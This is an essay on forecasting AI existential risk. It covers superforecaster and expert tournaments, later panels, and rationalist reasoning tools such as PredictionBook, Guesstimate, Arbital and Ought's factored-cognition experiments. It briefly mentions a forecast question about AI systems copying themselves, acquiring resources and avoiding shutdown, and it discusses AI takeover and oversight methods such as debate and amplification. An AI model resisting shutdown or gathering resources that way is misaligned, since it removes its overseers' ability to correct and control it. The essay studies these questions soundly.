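Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

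The organisers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions that ended in 2024 or 2030, but not on questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposed scoring people on such questions by how well they predicted other forecasters' judgments. If everyone in a group is trying to work out the truth, a person's best guess at the group's answer is often her own best estimate. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested this method in an experiment. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But nobody has been able to check whether the method works for forecasts that run to 2100.

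### What the two groups believed

These are the median probabilities for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are specialists in AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone.

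The two groups differed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who puts the chance of extinction well below 1% can still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways. The median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with the other, which asked for odds rather than a percentage and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect superforecasters and experts less, but the tournament did not test this. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either group's estimate, since both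 answered the same questions.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared estimates. This did not happen, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Many sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. An AI system would have to hunt down people on small islands and in remote villages who posed no threat to it. Others replied that it might use technology that nobody has thought of yet, or kill people as a side effect of something else, such as cooling the planet to make computers run better. Participants also disagreed about whether such a system would exist in time. Sceptics pointed to decades of failed predictions about AI, while their opponents pointed to how fast AI had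 improved in the past ten years.

A survey after the tournament separated these two disagreements. Among those who replied, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. The survey then asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The medians rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, which suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after people built AGI. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 AI experts replied and the questions differed in wording.

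The tournament's format made discussion harder. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another had wanted to talk by phone rather than leave comments for strangers. Participants also had to split their attention among many questions, most of them unrelated to AI. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

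Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when the answer can't embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

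The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has done much to spread concern about AI. Because of this selection effect, the experts' 3% may differ from a typical AI researcher's estimate.

### Searching for the facts that divided them

The institute then ran a smaller, more focused study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), with 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Such a catastrophe could be extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as a population below one million for a million years.

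The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which opponents worked together to research what they disagreed about, which is usually called an adversarial collaboration. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. This resembles the double crux exercise that CFAR taught, except that the participants put numbers on how much each answer would change their views.

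The data page for the study, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, has an example about a forecaster called Eve. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and the chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030 at 15%. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the answer to the cyberattack question wouldn't change her mind. If she would go up to 10%, however, either answer would change her estimate. She would have to go down to about 1.8% if no attack happened, because 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% is about 3%.

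Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together, since an answer that matters to both sides may shift them equally in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of these top questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

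Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including by causing large declines in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics were therefore far from certain that AI would turn out well, but they mostly expected any disaster to take longer or to leave many people alive.

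Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run experiments on the point in dispute, which isn't possible with human extinction.

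### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament asked 59 questions, many of them covering several dates, which made 172 forecasts in total. By 2025, 38 of these had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the predictions. Participants made their forecasts in October 2022 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

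Four of the outcomes concerned AI capabilities. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
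|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they still did not forecast well. On the newer Brier scale, a forecast of 8.6% for something that happens scores 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The four outcomes are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them.

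The superforecasters look somewhat worse than they may deserve, because the first forecasts about AI to fail will tend to be those that predicted later dates. Such a forecast can fail as soon as the event happens early, while a forecast that it will happen soon can't fail until the predicted date has passed.

Across all 38 outcomes, the superforecasters and the experts on each subject were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters made up for their worse results on AI by doing better on green technology, where both groups overestimated progress but the experts did so by more. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate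 only in AI, where progress was fast. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their field rather than knowledge of it.

Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that each trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat predicting that trends would continue.

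The institute had also hoped to use these results to learn whose views on extinction to trust, but accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate people had been the least worried, that would have been some evidence for the sceptics.

### A panel that keeps being surprised

The tournament recorded people's opinions in 2022. To track how opinions changed after that, the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in its first results that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

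The institute at first misreported those results, which shows how easily predictions about other people's answers can mislead. It had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it reported the answers as probabilities of each outcome. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critic pointed out the difference. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so reporting her answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress misstates her view. The institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

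At the end of 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating the progress" of AI. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so only two were new. That is a good reason to distrust the size of the jump, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

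The same thing nearly happened in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

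The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also compares people's answers with those they gave nine months earlier. Both groups rated how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Their median date for an AI model that can do eight-hour tasks at METR's 80% standard is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

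Superforecasters also expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do. The panel defines AGI as an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups see an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

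### Are the sceptics right?

One reason to trust the superforecasters about extinction is their record. They usually start from base rates, and predictions of the end of the world have always failed so far. Even if they were wrong about olympiad medals, they could still be right about extinction, because it requires many more things to go wrong after AI becomes very capable. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. This supports the superforecasters less than it seems to, because they outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss their forecasts together.

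Clancy finds the superforecasters more convincing on a related question, whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered diseases. He found that the answer could depend on which group one believes, because the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk about 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. If the sceptics are also right about AI, AI systems should keep passing tests sooner than expected, while the harm they do stays within what societies can handle. The forecasters who do well on the questions that end in 2030 should also be the less worried ones.

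Another possibility is that the superforecasters' habits fail when change has no precedent. Someone who starts from past frequencies and adjusts a little at a time will be late whenever the past is a poor guide. If so, their forecasts about AI should keep turning out too low, and they should keep raising them. So far both have happened. Conservation of expected evidence implies that a person who expects to raise her forecast later should raise it now.

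But the superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon capture, so they do not simply resist the idea of change. The success of the rule about trends also suggests that they could have kept using the past as a guide and still done better in 2022, by relying more on trends and less on their own adjustments. And they have revised their views of AI's importance more than the experts have, as good forecasters should after a run of surprises.

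Forecasting skill may also make no visible difference on these questions, because nobody finds out who was right. If so, accuracy on short-run forecasts should have little relation to a person's view of extinction, and more debate should not bring people closer to agreement. The near-zero correlation and the two failed attempts at persuasion are consistent with this. But 38 outcomes are a noisy measure of skill, so a modest link between skill and views on extinction could have gone unnoticed.

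If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that will be only weak evidence that the superforecasters judged the risk better than the experts. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03 to 1. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director argues that such forecasts are still worth collecting. People who debate AI policy already rely on beliefs about the risk, he says, and it helps to have those beliefs stated, even if both groups turn out to be wrong.

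Questions that end in 2030 will be more informative about the speed of AI progress. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it won't show whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

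## Reasoning software before language models

From 2008, rationalist programmers hoped that a good website would get people to write down and score their own forecasts without a tournament paying them to do it. Over the next decade or so, programmers in the same circles also built tools for practising calibration, estimating uncertain quantities, pooling forecasts and explaining difficult ideas. Software could reach far more people than a workshop and record how well they did.

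### Recording predictions

PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, is among the simplest of these tools. A user typed in a prediction such as "I will finish my thesis by June", gave it a probability and a deadline, and later marked it right or wrong. The site then showed how many of the user's 60% and 90% predictions had come true. According to its GitHub page, PredictionBook was written by the software firm TrikeApps, whose parent group later merged into Bellroy. The developers ran it as an unpaid side project and told LessWrong users that most of their charitable work was for the Singularity Institute. They would add features only if traffic grew.

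Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, analysed 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users. The scores are on the newer Brier scale, where answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Predictions made | Users | Average score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 48% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 39% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22% |
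| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11% |
| More than 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 6% |

The last column shows how far a group's predictions would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible score. For a group at 48%, a prediction of 90% should have been about 71%.

People who made more predictions scored better, but most of that gap is probably a selection effect rather than the result of practice. Rethink Priorities compared the first 50 predictions of the 76 most active users with their last 50. Their average score worsened slightly, from 0.153 to 0.156. They may have moved on to harder questions, because other people's scores on the same questions worsened by more, from 0.147 to 0.156. If practice explains the whole difference between those two declines, it improved the active users' scores by 0.006, while the gap between them and people who made a single prediction is 0.092. The most active users were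 good forecasters from the start, and may have practised elsewhere.

PredictionBook's owner archived the code in January 2024. Users can move their old predictions to a newer site, according to its launch post, *Fatebook*.

PredictionBook's users often had to wait months to find out whether they were right. The Credence Game told them within seconds. Andrew Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made it for CFAR in spring 2012. It asks which of two answers is correct, such as which of two rich people is richer, and the player picks one and says how sure she is. Critch's *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* explains the scoring, which is a version of the logarithmic score:

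points = 100 × log₂(p ÷ 0.5)

Here p is the probability she gave to the correct answer. If she is 80% sure, she gains 68 points for being right and loses 132 for being wrong. If she is 99% sure, she gains 99 or loses 564. Someone who is right 70% of the time gains 12 points a question on average if she says 70%, but loses an average of 10 if she says 90% and 100 if she says 99%.

CFAR used the game in its workshops, and three professors used it in a university course called "Sense, Sensibility, and Science". Critch hoped that practice on trivia would carry over to other subjects. A player learns how often she is right when she feels a certain degree of confidence, and that feeling may be much the same whether the question is about sport or politics. He invited social scientists to test this but does not report that anyone did. The weather forecasters who were well calibrated about rain but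 overconfident about general knowledge are a reason to doubt that the skill carries over.

One early player noticed that he was choosing probabilities to even out the game's chart of his calibration rather than to score points. A person can do this without learning which answers to trust.

Open Philanthropy's calibration game ended up much like PredictionBook. *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announced the game's public release, and since June 2024 the game's page has carried a notice that nobody is actively maintaining it.

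### Estimates with ranges

In 2015, the programmer Ozzie Gooen quit his job to build Guesstimate, a free spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain quantities, in which a cell can hold a range instead of a number. In his launch post, *Guesstimate*, Gooen (2015) explained that each range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. Users can choose among normal, lognormal and uniform distributions, according to a later guide, also called *Guesstimate*.

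Suppose a charity offers students a free book about reasoning. It expects 500 to 2,000 requests, at $4 to $16 per copy with postage, and has $12,000 to spend.

1. The charity's treasurer enters the two ranges and picks a lognormal distribution for each. This shape suits amounts that can't be negative and are as likely to be more than double the middle value as less than half of it. The middle values are 1,000 requests and $8.
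2. She adds a third cell that multiplies the first two.
3. Guesstimate draws a random value from each range and multiplies them. One draw might be 700 requests at $11, which makes $7,700. The next might be 1,600 at $9, or $14,400.
4. It does this about 5,000 times and sorts the totals. About 5% of them are below $3,000 and 5% are above $21,300. The middle total is about $8,000, and a quarter of the totals are over $12,000.

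If the treasurer had multiplied only the middle values, she would have got $8,000 and thought the budget was safe, even though the charity has a one in four chance of running out of money. If she had multiplied the two low values and the two high ones, she would have got $2,000 and $32,000. The higher figure could frighten her into cancelling, although the total exceeds it only about 1% of the time. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) quotes Guesstimate's warning against both shortcuts.

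The simulation also assumes that the two quantities are independent. If a large print run makes each copy cheaper, the simulation overstates the probability of the highest totals.

A bigger problem is that Guesstimate cannot check whether users' ranges are well calibrated. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects gave ranges that were far too narrow. If only half of the treasurer's "90%" ranges contain the true value, the chance of overspending is about 39% instead of 25%. At the launch, someone asked whether Guesstimate would help overconfident users calibrate themselves. Gooen said he planned to do that but had a lot of other statistical work to do first.

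Early users applied Guesstimate to AI safety. One built a model of how much a single additional researcher would reduce the risk of extinction. A critic can see which number in such a model she disagrees with, but the result still rests on guesses that nobody can check. Most uses were more ordinary. According to Guesstimate's documentation, small companies use it most, for forecasts and cost estimates, and the most popular model estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool.

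In 2019, Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which maintained Guesstimate and developed Squiggle, a small programming language for more complicated estimates of the same kind. Charitable funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), paid for most of this. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI now has no full-time staff but has enough money to keep both tools running for at least four years. It is closing two other tools, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working. Gooen writes that influential researchers still use Guesstimate and Squiggle, but he doesn't cite any test of whether their estimates became more accurate.

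### Pooling forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, which started in 2015, combines many people's forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Moderators decide the answer to each question using written rules, whereas on PredictionBook anyone could judge any prediction. Metaculus ranks its best forecasters and runs some competitions for prizes. It has received grants from Open Philanthropy and is still active in 2026, with AI systems also competing.

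Rethink Priorities looked at 798 resolved yes-or-no questions and found that the crowd was underconfident. On questions with less than a year to go, a typical crowd forecast of 80% should have been nearer 89%. One likely reason is that a median doesn't combine what different people know. Suppose five forecasters start from even odds, and each has an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds of an event. Each forecasts 67%, so the median is 67%. Someone who had all five pieces would arrive at odds of 32 to 1, or 97%.

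The record on AI is less clear. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the crowd scored 0.207, only a little better than answering 50% every time. But a simulation showed that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were uncertain and there were only 64 of them. The score therefore doesn't prove that the crowd knew almost nothing.

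These scores measure the crowd's accuracy, so they don't show whether people learned anything from taking part. Rethink Priorities had checked whether individual PredictionBook users improved with practice, but it could not do the same here because it could get only the crowd's forecasts.

### Arbital

Arbital was the most ambitious of these projects, and the only one whose founder published a detailed history of its failure. Yudkowsky proposed it in summer 2014 to Andreev, who had worked on the Credence Game. Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls that he looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that basically all of them were defunct, and declined. In January 2015, without a better idea for a company, he changed his mind. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code.

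By that summer they had a five-part plan: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings of pages and ratings of users. They planned to start with explanations and try to improve on Wikipedia. Each page would teach one concept and list its prerequisites. Arbital would then put together a sequence of pages for each reader, adding a page on odds for someone who wanted to learn Bayes' theorem but didn't know what odds were.

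They most wanted to explain AI safety. They worried that the general public would never trust a site full of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, so they turned to mathematics to attract a wider audience first.

Yudkowsky and Andreev disagreed about when to look for users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from people's reactions. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give useful feedback on a product they hadn't seen working, and said he could bring in users once it was ready. The product was never ready enough to test that claim. They gave MIRI's staff a private version at the end of 2015, but many months passed before anyone there other than Yudkowsky began to use it.

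Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined Arbital in spring 2016. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came through a link from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem. Many people told the team they wanted intuitive explanations of mathematics, but Andreev took some time to see that they wanted to read these explanations and that almost nobody would write them.

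Yudkowsky wrote a new guide to Bayes' theorem to show what Arbital could do, and readers loved it. Andreev couldn't tell whether the format had helped or whether Yudkowsky just explained things well. The team could have found out by giving half the visitors the same text as an ordinary web page and asking everyone to solve a problem at the end.

In August 2016, about nine investors put $300,000 into Arbital, mostly because of Yudkowsky's involvement. Around the same time, the three staff decided to stop waiting for his instructions and run the project themselves. They switched its focus from explanations to debate. Bloggers would write posts on Arbital and create a page for each claim they discussed, and readers would vote on each claim by giving it a probability or saying how much they agreed.

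One such page, by Zolayvar (2016), was about CFAR's turn towards AI safety. Salamon commented that she wanted a "wrong question button" because she felt the format pushed people to argue about whether the sentence was true, when they needed to ask what it meant or whether there was a third option. A probability is useful only once people agree on what they are estimating, which they don't in many arguments about AI.

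Andreev burnt out at the start of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that people would not work to improve online debate, however much they said they wanted it. Rogstad and Zolayvar disagreed and left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform for mathematicians, because they already blogged. He emailed more than a hundred of them, and a good number were enthusiastic. But he burnt out again that summer, and by January 2018 he was closing the company and handing the software to MIRI. LessWrong imported Arbital's pages in 2025, so people can still read the explanations.

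Someone with start-up experience replied to Andreev with a list of simple tests the team could have run before writing any software. The team could have asked people to write explanations for free, and published a single guide as a plain web page to see whether readers came back. On this view, Arbital failed because its founders spent years building before checking whether anyone would contribute. A more sympathetic reading is that nobody tried Yudkowsky's full design, because the team completed only parts of it. Andreev wrote that following Yudkowsky's approach for longer might have turned out better.

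### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied whether people could solve a large problem together if each of them saw only a small piece of it. Ought calls this factored cognition. For its best-documented experiment, Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert reads a whole review and writes a claim about it that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations.
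2. The expert builds a case for the claim, even if it is false. The case consists of several smaller claims, each backed by short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert adds quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who haven't read the review each see one step. Some see the smaller claims and estimate how likely the main claim would be if they were all true. Others see the quotations for one smaller claim and estimate how likely that claim is.
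5. Ought accepts the main claim only if the judges find every step convincing.

The table compares this with two simpler versions. In one, judges saw only the main claim, and in the other they also saw quotations.

| What judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% (2 of 2) |
| Claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
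| Steps with smaller claims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Splitting up the argument helped judges catch false claims, though they also rejected more than half of the true ones. This result depends on how Ought combined the judges' answers. At least four judges assessed each step, they often disagreed widely, and Ought chose the rules in the table after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, judges given smaller claims were right only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Ought could not show that splitting up the argument worked better than providing quotations alone.

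Judges often failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased the film was spreading. But he was pleased because of its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

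Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments hard to accept. If judges correctly pass a sound step 85% of the time, they will accept a sound argument with four steps about 52% of the time, and one with twenty steps about 4% of the time. Long arguments need much more reliable judges or a way to recheck rejected steps.

Ought was interested in film reviews because they could stand in for problems too large for one person to check. Suppose an AI system writes ten thousand pages arguing that a new reactor is safe. No engineer could master all of it, but if each step is small enough to check without the rest, a thousand engineers could share the work. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* links the research to two proposals for supervising AI systems that may come to know more than their supervisors:

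- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has won. The judge usually sees the whole exchange, whereas Ought's judges saw one step each.
- In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. Engineers train a new AI system to give the answers that this team gives, and then use copies of it as the assistants for harder questions.

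Both depend on people judging an answer correctly when they can't examine everything behind it. If people can't do this for a one-page film review, there is reason to worry about relying on their judgment for a reactor. But the experiment was a small first attempt, with 49 claims and short arguments. Ought suggested remedies, such as letting the second expert explain an objection in words, but had not tried them when it published the results.

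The method also took a lot of work. The version with smaller claims needed 1,552 judgments, about 32 for each claim, to settle something that one person could check by reading a page. Ought later turned to language models and built Elicit, an AI research assistant. A reader commenting on Evans's post asked what had happened to the experiments and what that implied for this way of supervising AI.

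### Why so few people used them

The obvious explanation for the low use of these tools is the effort they required. About 63% of PredictionBook's users made fewer than five predictions, and Arbital's readers wouldn't write for it. Andreev thought social media had taken up people's free time, so few would spend fifteen minutes linking claims to a blog post when they could be on Facebook.

But people do work hard online without pay, for example on Wikipedia. One person who had declined to write for Arbital found writing for Math StackExchange, a mathematics question-and-answer site, almost too addictive. There he answered a particular person, could see what confused them, and got thanks within minutes. An Arbital page had no particular reader, and it might depend on other people's explanations that he hadn't checked. So the lack of a quick reward seems to have mattered more than the amount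 of work.

Predictions also give slow feedback. Those on PredictionBook took about eleven months on average to come due, a long wait for someone who wants to know whether she is overconfident. Faster feedback isn't enough by itself. The Credence Game gives immediate feedback, but it tests players on trivia that many of them don't care about, and there is no evidence that the skill transfers.

The tools also suited people who were already careful. People who never doubt themselves have little reason to look for a prediction website, and those who enjoy using one probably checked their beliefs before they found it. PredictionBook's figures are consistent with this. The regulars' first 50 predictions were about as good as their last 50, and the people with the most to learn left after one prediction.

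That is a serious failing if the aim was to raise the public's standard of reasoning, but less so if it was to help a few people who make important decisions about AI. Gooen did choose to build for altruistic researchers rather than large companies. He thought the corporate market was small, and that building for it would have made the tools less useful to the researchers. As a result, QURI depended on donors. Two funds that supported this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, closed fairly quickly, and Gooen found that most effective altruist funders now concentrate on other areas, such as technical AI safety.

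## The passage from training people to building AI reasoning tools

Ought's experiment on film reviews took 1,552 human judgments to check 49 claims. Language models later became good enough to read a quotation and judge what it supports, which made this kind of work cheap. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) guesses that a good model can check a short social media post and write a correction for between one and ten cents. At that price, 1,552 judgments would cost between $16 and $155.

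Ought used language models to build Elicit, an AI reasoning assistant mainly for people who need to make sense of scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had also founded Ought. In an October 2025 talk, published as Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, he showed how an unfinished version handles the question of what would happen if California tried to secede:

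1. Elicit asks the user which sources count, such as federal statutes or Supreme Court cases, and what she wants to know about each outcome.
2. It writes a plan for searching the sources, extracting data from them and combining the results.
3. It groups the possible outcomes into a few scenarios, such as the courts blocking secession or the two sides negotiating it.
4. It fills in a table with each scenario's probability, political consequences and likely timing.
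5. The user can click on an entry to see the quotation behind it, or read the plan to see why the table looks as it does.

Someone who clicks on an entry in an Elicit table sees the passage that Elicit selected. This keeps Ought's idea that a person can check a long piece of work in small parts. It may also keep a weakness of Ought's experiment, in which judges often failed to notice missing evidence, because the user doesn't see the passages that Elicit left out.

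### The case for hurrying

Forethought's writers and Elicit's founders call their field AI for epistemics, which means building AI tools that help people and groups find out what is true. Their main argument resembles the one Yudkowsky made in 2009. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that because hardly any powerful person wants AI to take over, a takeover would mostly result from "unforced errors" by people who underestimated the danger. The author guesses that the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

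That guess depends on better-calibrated people worrying more than today's leaders do. The superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had excellent records, yet their median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Either people with good records can still underestimate the risk, or there is less risk to remove than Forethought's author thinks.

Another argument is that AI will by default speed up building things more than understanding their consequences, because it is easier to train AI on tasks whose results can be checked quickly. A programmer can run new code and see at once whether it works, but a government may wait years to learn whether its strategy was wise. Stuhlmüller wants people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. He thinks there may be only 6 to 12 months between human-level AI and superintelligence,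 so the tools need to be well on their way into use before then.

A sceptic on LessWrong replied to Forethought that the gap has already opened. AI has improved greatly at mathematics and coding, he wrote, but he still can't give it a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its verdict on the conclusions. Another reader expected language models' general reasoning to improve as developers made them better at monitoring their own thinking. If the sceptic is right, reasoning tools will be hardest to build for the questions where people most need them.

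Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends starting now on the work that takes time, such as collecting examples of wise decisions to train on, rather than waiting for AI to become good enough to build these tools itself. It predicts that anyone with enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong versions quickly. But computing power won't give a tool a good reputation or supply a way to check its answers on hard questions.

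People may also agree more easily on a tool before they know its results. A government and its opposition might both accept an AI system for estimating the effects of new laws if neither yet has a bill for it to assess. Once the system has produced an unfavourable estimate for one side's bill, that side has a reason to reject the system.

### A hackathon and a fellowship

Many of the same people took part in the new work. In early 2025, Elicit and the charitable funding platform Manifund held a hackathon for about 40 people. They included Gooen, who had built Guesstimate, and Habryka, who had recommended the grant for olympiad medallists. One participant used a language model to look for double cruxes in a weekly debate between two New York Times columnists. Another had a model read what he had typed over the past two days and suggest predictions about his projects for him to enter in Fatebook.

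One of the winning projects searched scientific papers for errors serious enough to justify a retraction. A reader who tried it on a paper got a retraction score of 90%, apparently because the model wrongly treated the paper's date, December 2024, as a future date. Stuhlmüller had told participants that the main challenge was finding out whether a tool improves people's thinking or is merely fun to use, a question CFAR had also faced about its classes.

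The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps to start new organisations, then paid people to work on such tools full-time. FLF is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which some of CFAR's guests had helped to found. Its 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Each fellow received between $25,000 and $50,000 and could use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fellows explored ideas and built prototypes, which they could present to possible funders at the end.

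FLF thought the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It worried that leaders would be disoriented by rapid change, misunderstand their situation or fail to act together. At CFAR's old price of $3,900, one stipend would have paid for 6 to 12 workshop places, so the spending makes sense only if the tools reach far more people than a workshop can.

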